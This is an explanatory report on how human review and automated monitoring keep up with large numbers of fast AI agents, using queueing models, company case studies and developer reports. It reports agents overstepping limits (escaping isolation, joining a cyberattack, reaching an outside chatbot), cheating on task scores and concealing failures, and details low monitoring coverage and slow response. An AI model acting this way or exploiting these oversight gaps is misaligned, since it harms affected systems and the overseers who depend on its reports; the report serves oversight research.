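In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that could attract more readers by recommending misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Neither the quality of the model nor a team's result on one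 task predicted the result on another.

The main cause on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in the team tested the whole program less often than the single agent did. When they saw that it missed sick patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it, since the fault usually lay outside their own part. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

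Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down safety requirements for the whole program and to make one agent, which could change any file, responsible for meeting them. That agent had the same weights as the others, so the improvement came from how the developer organised the copies.

These experiments don't show that increasing the number of copies alone makes them less safe. The teams differed from the single agent in both size and how they divided the work. If 30,000 copies each do a complete task of their own, no copy can leave a problem to the others. The tasks also made agents choose between two goals, and an agent that stays within its assigned part is usually doing what its developer wants. No one has shown that results from nine agents extend to thousands.

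Larger groups can also influence their members' choices. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that agents with no preference between two options when tested alone can develop a shared one after repeated interactions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), each agent states its opinion after learning which of two opinions every other agent supports. The population usually has one opinion it settles on when it starts evenly split, but conformity can lead it to the other. This happens only with some models and some pairs of opinions. These choices are far simpler than a research project, but testing a single copy would still miss the effect.

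### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI for the inquiry described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account from an Argentine university, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

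A developer that planned to run these agents separately might have seen no reason to test them as a group. The incident shows that a plan to keep copies apart doesn't by itself justify treating them as independent. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from their interaction, because that would require knowing what the same agents would have done if they had actually been separate.

### Which evidence carries over

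A failure rate measured on one copy applies to thousands if the copies have the same weights and do the same kind of work separately. The developer can multiply the rate by the number of tasks and decide whether that many failures is tolerable. Three wrong figures a day in draft reports may be acceptable, but if the failures are irreversible actions, the developer needs either a much lower rate or some way to stop them in time.

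Once copies share files, exchange messages or divide a job, results from single copies can't replace a test of the group. The test has to divide the work the same way the real project does. It should cover more than one kind of task, since the gap for Mythos Preview was 59 points on one kind and 3 on another. It should also include a case where the barriers between supposedly separate copies fail.

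A developer could test whether the number of copies itself matters by running the same work in a closed environment with 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and comparing the number of serious failures per million tasks. In the example above, a thousand copies do 100,000 tasks a day. If interaction between copies raised the failure rate from one in a million to one in 10,000, about ten failures would appear on the first day. If it only doubled the rate, a failure would appear every five days instead of every ten, and the developer would need months to be sure of the difference.

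## How much AI work can a fixed number of people review?

Testing before release can miss failures that are rare for one copy but happen every day across thousands. To catch them, a developer needs people to check work as the agents produce it. Starting ten thousand more copies can take hours, but hiring and training reviewers takes months, so the number of reviewers is roughly fixed when a faster or more numerous successor arrives.

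### Review coverage

Review capacity is the amount of work that the available people can check properly in a given time. Review coverage is the share of AI work that a person checks:

coverage = items the reviewers can check per day ÷ items the agents produce per day

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose 100 reviewers each check 20 items a day, which gives them 24 minutes per item. Together they check 2,000 items. If the agents produce 10,000, coverage is 20%.

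A successor that produces work of the same quality, but is five times as fast and runs in ten times as many copies, produces 500,000 items a day, and coverage falls to 0.4%. To restore coverage to 20%, the developer would need 5,000 reviewers, or 100 reviewers who spend 29 seconds on each item they review.

If 1% of items are faulty and the reviewers notice 70% of the faults in the items they check, they catch 14 faults a day with either model, but the number that gets past them each day rises from 86 to 4,986.

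This calculation assumes that reviewers pick items at random. They can do better by checking the riskiest items first. If one item in a hundred could do serious harm, the old model produced 100 of these a day, and the reviewers could check them all. The new model produces 5,000 a day, and the reviewers could check only 40% of them even if they looked at nothing else.

### When work has to wait for approval

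Low coverage means most work goes ahead unchecked. A developer could instead hold every item until someone approves it, but then the items would form a queue.

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, describes any queue that is stable on average:

average number of items in the queue = average arrivals per day × average days each item spends there

The queue includes items under review. The table applies the law to one reviewer who can check 20 items a day on average. It uses the simplest standard model, in which items arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others.

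| Items arriving per day | Average days until approved | Average items in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 19.8 | 5 | 99 |
| 25 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The averages can only stay constant if items leave the queue as fast as they arrive. The reviewer can approve at most 20 a day, so when 25 arrive, the queue grows by five every day and no constant queue length or waiting time satisfies the law. After 40 days the queue holds about 200 items, and a new one has to wait ten days. The table also shows that long waits begin before the reviewer reaches full capacity, and a reviewer who is busy 99% of the time takes days to get to a new item.

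The successor's first day of work would leave the 100 reviewers in the example with a backlog of 498,000 items, which would take them 249 working days to review. A developer that insisted on approving everything would have to leave the agents idle, and would get 2,000 approved items a day from the successor, the same number as from its predecessor. The developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to let most work through unchecked.

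A team that normally keeps up can still fall behind after a sudden surge. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident in which automated monitors flag 5,000 pieces of agent activity at once. Anthropic's staff currently do about 50 reviews a week, and at that rate clearing the backlog would take almost two years. But the company may be able to do far more, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency.

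### Volume and response time

Making an AI ten times faster increases the volume of work as much as running ten times as many copies, but it also lets a single agent do more before anyone stops it. Response time is the delay between an AI's action and a person's effective intervention. The table assumes a response time of 2.5 hours and measures work in hours of the predecessor's time.

| Model | Items per day | Coverage | Work one agent does in 2.5 hours |
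|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 10,000 | 20% | 2.5 hours |
| Ten times as many copies | 100,000 | 2% | 2.5 hours |
| Ten times as fast | 100,000 | 2% | 25 hours |
| Five times as fast, ten times as many copies | 500,000 | 0.4% | 12.5 hours |

Ten times as many copies would cause ten times as many incidents, but each incident would be as small as before unless several copies went wrong together. A faster copy can get much further in the same time through a plan in which each step depends on the last, such as finding a flaw in a system, breaking in, and using the access to reach other systems.

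The 2.5 hours come from an incident in September 2026, in which one of OpenAI's agents used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues divide response time into the time until a monitor flags the activity, the time until a person looks at the flag, and the time that person takes to deal with the problem. OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began.

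More reviewers would have saved at most three minutes here, because the case barely waited for a reviewer. Most of the time passed after someone had started looking at it. If the agent had been ten times as fast, OpenAI would have had to stop it within about 15 minutes to limit it to the same 2.5 hours of work, and the monitor alone could have taken that long.

In a surge, however, high volume also lengthens response time, because flags have to wait in a queue. Reid and colleagues' list of possible failures of multi-agent systems includes oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

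### How many agents can one person supervise?

Many reviewers supervise several agents at once, answering questions and correcting mistakes during the work, besides checking finished items. Researchers at Brigham Young University studied the same arrangement with robots in the early 2000s. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at the same time.

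It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up its attention demand. This is the interaction time divided by the sum of both times. If one robot takes up a seventh of a person's attention, that person can handle seven of them, so

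fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose an AI agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time to understand what it has done and tell it how to continue. The fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can keep busy, is (30 + 5) ÷ 5 = 7. A successor ten times as fast reaches the same point after 3 minutes, but the person still needs 5 minutes. The fan-out falls to (3 + 5) ÷ 5 = 1.6, so one person can't keep even two of the faster agents busy.

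The person also gets no more work out of the faster agents. With either model, 5 minutes of attention supports as much work as the predecessor does in 30 minutes, so an hour of attention supports 6 hours of the predecessor's work. Running more copies doesn't help either, since the fan-out stays at 7 and ten times as many agents need ten times as many supervisors. A supervisor can achieve more only if the agents get further before they need help, or if each interaction becomes shorter. Under the formula, agents sit idle for long periods when people open more sessions than they can attend to. The long idle times of Anthropic's agent sessions may therefore mean that some staff are already past their limit, though sessions left open overnight could also explain part of the idle time.

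Experiments with robots suggest the formula is optimistic. Researchers can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, and on search tasks extra robots eventually add very little. The formula also assumes that the robots work independently. If they have to cooperate, the operator needs extra time to track how they affect one another. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment on teams of operators with a computer simulation, and found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. This fits the queueing table, in which a reviewer who is almost always busy responds very slowly.

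Neglect time is also harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends partly on how long the developer decides to trust them. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses robots' tolerance of neglect to work out when an operator has time for other robots. A neglected robot usually gets stuck or runs out of things to do, so its operator can see that it needs attention. An agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on for hours, producing work that looks fine. A developer that lets agents work for five hours between checks instead of 30 minutes raises the fan-out from 7 to 61, but this gives the supervisor no new evidence about whether the agents can be trusted for that long.

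### What happens to attention under load

The example so far has assumed that reviewers check a fixed 20 items a day and always notice 70% of the faults in them. In practice they can check more items by checking each one less carefully. If they double their pace to 40 items a day but notice less than 35% of the faults, they catch fewer faults than before.

Attention also declines the longer someone works on a task, even at a slow pace. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, occurs in many tasks where people watch for rare events. Watching an agent that is nearly always right is a task of this kind. However, a code reviewer has to work out what a fault would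 look like, while Mackworth's volunteers had a simple signal to look for.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues from earlier research that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. One problem is approval fatigue. Many agents ask permission before they act, and users who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's agents act once every 80 seconds on average, as estimated earlier. If agents acted at that rate and had to ask before every action, a person overseeing eight of them would have to answer a request every ten seconds, or every second if the agents became ten times as fast.

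Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, and they rely more on rules of thumb when they are mentally overloaded. For example, experienced developers who supervise coding agents assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they miss problems that review is supposed to catch, such as an agent departing from its plan or writing code only to pass the tests.

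Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI for their own work. Professional reviewers with no stake in finishing the task might do better.

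An Anthropic trial comes closer to testing how people approve an agent's proposals. According to Pistillo and colleagues, participants in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) made judgement calls about research with help from an AI agent that the experimenters had secretly assigned to favour one option. They chose that option 86% of the time. To judge the agent's influence, we would also need to know how often people would choose that option without it. Because the agent was steering people deliberately, the trial also doesn't show how often a busy reviewer would approve an agent's unintentional errors.

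It is unknown whether AI developers' own reviewers have these problems. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays and recording how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a developer plants flaws in AI agents' work, and note that no developer has published one for its human reviewers.

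Some remedies for reviewer fatigue also reduce how much people can check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and building pauses into the software to make reviewers stop and think. If reviewers can concentrate for only half the day, the 100 people in the example can properly check 1,000 items a day, or 0.2% of the successor's work.

### How long would it take to read the Navier–Stokes run?

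OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows how much more AI can write than a person can read. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through its 130 billion tokens. The calculation requires a number of words per token and a reading speed. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for programmers, gives a rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies and finds that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute.

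130 billion tokens × 0.75 = 97.5 billion words

97.5 billion words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 410 million minutes ≈ 6.8 million hours

Reading for 6.8 million hours would take one person 3,500 years at 1,950 working hours a year, or about 4,550 years at 1,500. About 78,000 people would have had to read nonstop for all 88 hours of the run to keep up with the agents as they wrote.

Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites research showing that people can't exceed 1,000 without severe loss of understanding. Even at 1,000 words a minute, the run would take more than 800 years to read. The estimated reading time is probably too low for a careful reader, because both conversion figures are for ordinary English. Mathematical notation and code need more tokens for the same amount of content, and a mathematician may spend an hour on one page of a proof.

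Reviewers can find out whether the proof is right without reading all 130 billion tokens, most of which went into attempts that failed, repeated one another or led to something better. They need only the final proof, and the Lean check spares them most of the work of reviewing it. A few specialists can do the rest, which is mainly confirming that the formal statement matches the original problem.

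Checking the proof does not reveal how the agents behaved during the run. An agent could have tried to break out of its restricted environment and still contributed a correct step. OpenAI states that it kept the same monitoring and isolation as in its other tests of leading models. An independent reviewer could start with the 2.7 million messages the agents sent one another during the Navier–Stokes work. At ten seconds each, one person would need about four working years to read them, a thousandth of the time needed to read the whole run. A team of 50 could finish in a month, but they would see only what the agents told each other.

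Even someone who read all of an AI's work might misunderstand it. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases in which AI agents carried out alignment research at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong or biased impressions. When researchers told the models to raise their score on a task, some cheated openly, and it was hard to predict in which runs. A small team can read a couple of hundred changes in full, so unlike a Navier–Stokes reader, these researchers were not short of reading time. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove their actions and that their reports sometimes conceal failures, so an agent's account of its work can also mislead a patient reader.

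## What has happened to human review as AI output has grown?

A company whose agents produce more than its staff can check has to hire reviewers, let work queue, check it less carefully, or let some of it through unchecked. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for two years, during which it did some of each. The leading AI developers have published much less about their own reviewers, and most of their figures concern safety monitoring rather than code review.

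### A company that set out to double its output

The company, which the researchers don't name, sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a company's code, which colleagues can review before the author merges it into the shared version. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use.

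The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 to $856 per developer, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold.

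Engineers don't seem to have cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. Longer changes aren't necessarily more useful, though, because AI tools may write wordier code.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in a developer's output after they start using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In a made-up example, a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who change nothing go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by a factor of 1.3 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 ÷ 1.1,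 or about 18%. The design is "staggered" because developers start at different times. In its simplest form, the statistical model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of that month + *β* × (1 if the developer used AI that month, otherwise 0) + chance variation

Here *β* was 0.20, or 22% more pull requests. When the researchers also let the effect grow with a developer's accumulated use, output was about 12% higher at the start and 46% higher at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who haven't yet started, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute to the passage of time a rise that AI caused. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is still much less certain than its direction.

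The company's reviewers had the same number of changes to check, whatever caused the increase. The cause matters more when comparing this case with a successor model of equal quality, because three new Claude models came out during the study and each may have written better code than the last. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of these improvements from that of heavier use, but couldn't. When they tested their method on a made-up release in August 2025, a month when no model came out, they found as large an effect as for the real releases.

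### Three times the changes and one and a half times the reviewers

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold from their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The first two columns below give the shares that He and colleagues report. The last two are approximations calculated from those shares and the growth in volume.

| Pull requests | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number, for every 100 before | Number by April 2026 |
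|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| With no human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, though people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. If each reviewer had reviewed only as many as before, the share would have fallen to about 43%. But most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

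A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found no fault. If the AI's code was improving, more changes would also have deserved approval without comment. However, it would be a coincidence if the need for comments had fallen just enough to keep the number each reviewer wrote constant while the volume per reviewer doubled.

An engineer can surely do more than three commented reviews a month. These engineers reviewed alongside their own work, and the company had set them a target for merging changes but none for reviewing them. The shortage was in the time they gave to review, which the company could have increased by accepting somewhat less output. So the case doesn't show how much these engineers could have reviewed if reviewing had been their main job.

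AI-written changes also seem to have taken more of reviewers' attention. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They were as likely as the others to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision. The pull requests with the label may have involved somewhat harder work, so this comparison can't establish that AI authorship caused the delay.

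The previous section's queueing model predicts that delays will grow when more work arrives than reviewers can handle, and for a while they did. He and colleagues measured the time from a change's first saved edit to its merge. The slowest tenth of merged changes took longer than about 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this threshold fell in 2026. For changes that received a commented human review, the threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth began. The overall threshold fell because more changes skipped the slow queue. Late in the study, the company had begun to send some of them through AI review and automatic approval.

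### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell slightly, and the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. If less careful review had let many more faulty changes through, the share reverted should have risen.

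This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Suppose 2% of changes normally end in a revert, and reviewers used to stop another 5% that were faulty. If half of those faulty changes had started to get through and visibly broken the product, the revert rate would have more than doubled.

The flat rate has several possible explanations, though. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have caught. The reviews people stopped doing may never have caught many serious faults, which is plausible because half of all changes were already being approved without comment. Or faults may have got through that nobody has noticed yet.

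Developers revert a change only if they notice something wrong with it, and they may notice less when they have read less of the code. Suppose that 4% of merged changes used to have a serious fault and that developers found and reverted half of these, for a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are now faulty but developers find only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%. The old process left 2 serious faults in the product for every 100 changes. There are now 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 19 serious faults would remain in them. Even if the fault rate and the share found had both stayed the same, about 6 would remain.

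Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of known bugs, so they couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They also checked what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. These developers opened more bug fixes in the same part of the code, but the increase in new features was nearly as large, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with repairs in particular. The check misses repairs made by other people or after the two weeks.

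Some faults would never show up in figures like these. A security hole may do no damage until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands causes problems only when someone has to change it. At an AI company, an agent could weaken a test meant to catch dangerous behaviour in the next model. The software would still run, so nobody would have a reason to revert the change.

### Human reviewers who follow an AI reviewer

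The shift to automated review extends beyond one company. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divided each project's history into three periods, the first before any generative AI reviewer took part, the second starting with the first language-model reviewer, and the third starting with the first AI agent reviewer. Language-model reviewers comment on the code they are given, while agents can also look things up elsewhere in the project and run tools.

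In nearly half the projects, use of AI reviewers grew gradually, and agents took part in 36% of pull requests in the last period. Another third made little use of language-model reviewers but then quickly adopted agents, which took part in 76% of pull requests. The time to a decision fell in both groups, from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in the first and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the second. The remaining projects, which had used language-model reviewers heavily as soon as they adopted them, saw no significant change in review speed.

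Dividing review time by the number of lines makes reviews of large changes look faster. A decision that takes two days counts as four days per thousand lines for a 500-line change, but as two for a 1,000-line change. In the two groups that sped up, the reviews that involved agents tended to be of larger changes, so part of the measured gain may come from dividing by lines.

The records of who wrote what, and in which order, are more informative. When an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, after an agent had summarised a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change. Under He and colleagues' definitions, this would count as a review with a written human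 comment, so even the 21% of changes at their company that got such a comment may include some that no person examined closely.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faster reviews were no better, but their evidence is weaker here. They looked for "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. Pull requests with AI reviewers usually had more of them. Most of the difference came from a smell called "review buddies", in which one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. This applied to 16% of pull requests with only human reviewers and 53% of those that involved agents. A project that has the same AI agent read every pull request will automatically show this smell, however many faults the agent finds. The smell is still a sign of heavy dependence on a single reviewer, which can miss the same kind of fault in every pull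 request.

### How developers check their own agents

Pull-request records show who commented and when, but not what the person looked at first. In interviews in July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) asked 17 developers who regularly used coding agents how they kept the agents under control. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

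The developers did much of this work before an agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files that the agent must never delete, and planned the work with it. They also cut large jobs into small ones so that each result would be quick to test. Almost nobody watched an agent while it worked, and most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong. This lack of supervision may do little harm when tasks are small, because the agent soon finishes and the developer sees the result. It would be riskier with an agent that works alone for hours, or with one so fast that it does hours of work before the developer checks on it.

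How closely developers read the finished code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues in meetings relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents work freely on prototypes. Several complained that they had to review all the code again after each correction, since an agent that fixes one thing may change others. A faster agent returns the corrected code sooner, but rereading it takes just as long.

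Many of the developers used shortcuts. Besides relying on plans and test results, some skimmed the agent's summaries or the names of the functions it had written. One had the agent draw a diagram of its changes. He or she also usually gave a task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because when two different models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

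One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer told the researchers. A company's records would show a complete human review. The developer had taken the time but didn't know enough to judge the code, so a second reading wouldn't have helped much.

Seventeen people, most of them at one well-funded company, are too small a sample to establish how common these habits are. The agents of mid-2025 were also weaker than today's, which may have made their users more careful or less careful. But the interviews took place within about two months of the mandate at He and colleagues' company, long before its output doubled. So some developers were already taking these shortcuts when they had far less AI-written code to review, and giving them less to review might not end the shortcuts.

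### Safety monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers use agents to build and test their next models, so work that nobody reads could affect the evidence that those models are safe. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of its code changes that a person reviews. The published figures mainly cover safety monitoring, in which an AI model checks records of agents' work for misbehaviour, such as attempts to sabotage research or get around restrictions.

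At Anthropic, such monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A transcript is the record of what one agent did and wrote. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic hasn't published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues infer it from another of the company's figures, that the monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand:

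100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week

People would read between one in two million and one in a million, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. This calculation assumes that both of Anthropic's figures describe the same monitors over the same period. It covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, and what happens on the others is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues use a much more cautious limit in their summary, under 0.01%.

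For OpenAI, they infer from a company report of March 2026 that its monitoring sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs for review, or 1 to 10 in every 100,000. That share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's staff are more thorough, because its figure counts cases sent for review while Anthropic's counts cases that people read. The companies may also divide an agent's work into transcripts or runs differently, and OpenAI's monitoring covers most, but not all, of the settings where it uses its models.

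Comparing these percentages with the 68% of changes that got a human review at the software company would be a worse mistake. An Anthropic engineer who reads an agent's code before merging it has reviewed that code but isn't counted among the 50. Someone who approves the finished code may also never see what else the agent did while writing it.

Reading 50 transcripts a week may be enough, but only if the monitors and filters pick out the right ones. If people picked them at random and one transcript in a million recorded something serious, they would find a serious case about once in 400 years. With 100 million transcripts a week, there would be 100 serious cases a week. If the monitors flagged 90 of these among some 100,000 flags, the filters would have to rank those 90 first. Even with perfect filters, people would read only 50 of the 90.

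Nobody outside the companies can tell how well this selection works. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI systems summarise the transcripts and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

Anthropic reports that its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is new. At the average pace estimated earlier, one action every 80 seconds, an agent running around the clock takes about 7,500 actions in a week. The agent will usually have finished by the time someone reads the transcript, so the reader can still discover a problem with the model but will be too late to stop that agent. To stop harmful actions in time, Anthropic relies on automated screening of each action before it is taken, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that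 an agent can keep looking for a way around a block.

OpenAI can respond faster. In the September 2026 incident described in the previous section, a person was reviewing the case within 18 minutes, but the agent ran for another 2.5 hours. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that its staff are supposed to dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, the reviewer took five times as long as it allows. A single case that OpenAI chose to disclose can't establish a typical response time, but it does show that a large company with a working monitor and an available reviewer can still take hours to stop an agent.

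### Agents that wait for people

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic forecast that its engineers would stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code was as good as theirs. If they couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, human review would become the bottleneck in AI development. The company saw the same thing happening in computer security. In the first weeks of a project to find weaknesses in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones, and repairing them became the slow part of the job.

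Human review slows a company down only if work has to go through it. At He and colleagues' company, much of the work bypassed human reviewers. Anthropic may be moving in the same direction. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, and for a year Anthropic's staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often. Anthropic presents this decline as a sign that Claude's code works, and it probably is. But staff would also make fewer corrections if they were paying less attention, and it's impossible to tell from the correction rate alone whether that is happening.

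People can check the outcome of some work without reading everything that led to it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Reviewing the fixes at 15 minutes each would have taken 200 hours, or five working weeks. The drop in errors is strong evidence that the fixes did their job, whether or not anyone read them all, but it doesn't show whether they had side effects elsewhere.

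Anthropic's agent sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for human input, but this figure doesn't directly measure the review bottleneck. The person may be reading the agent's work, deciding what to ask for next, busy with another session, or asleep. A waiting session also wastes little computing capacity, because the chips can serve other agents in the meantime.

Pistillo and colleagues treat the waiting time mainly as a temptation. The more of the process a company automates, the more it gains by removing the people who are left. Greater speed has the same effect, as a session with 80% waiting time illustrates:

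| | Agent works | Agent waits for a person | Whole session | Speed-up if nobody has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 hours | 5 times |
| Successor ten times as fast | 6 minutes | 4 hours | 4 hours 6 minutes | 41 times |

If people keep answering at their old pace, the successor shortens the session by less than a fifth. Nearly all of the benefit of a tenfold increase in speed would therefore depend on letting agents continue without an answer. The last column assumes that the agents would do equally good work alone, which is doubtful. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had left an agent to work alone on a large project. It made an important technical decision in one part, forgot it hours later, and made a different one in another part, which made the pieces very hard to fit together.

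## Can AI reviewers, tests and spot checks replace human review?

Auditors of a large company examine only a sample of its invoices, use software to check the sums, and rely partly on reviews others have already done. A developer whose agents produce 500,000 items a day could work similarly, with AI systems doing most of the reviewing.

### Spot checks

Suppose reviewers check a random share *f* of the agents' work. If there are *k* bad actions, each in a different item, they miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. As with repeated attempts at one problem, the chance that they check at least one is therefore

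1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

In the earlier example, 100 reviewers check 2,000 items a day, which is 20% of the predecessor's work but only 0.4% of the work of a successor with fifty times the output.

| Bad actions | Chance of checking at least one at 20% coverage | At 0.4% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 3.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of *k* bad actions, reviewers need to check a share of about 3 ÷ *k* of the successor's work. For 100 bad actions, that is 3%, or 15,000 items a day, which is over seven times what these reviewers can check.

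The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they look at. If they recognise only a share *r*, *f* becomes *f* × *r*, and with *r* = 70% the chance of catching at least one of 100 bad actions falls from 33% to 24%. Even 24% is too optimistic if reviewers always miss certain kinds of bad action because they don't understand them. For those kinds *r* is zero, and more checking doesn't help.

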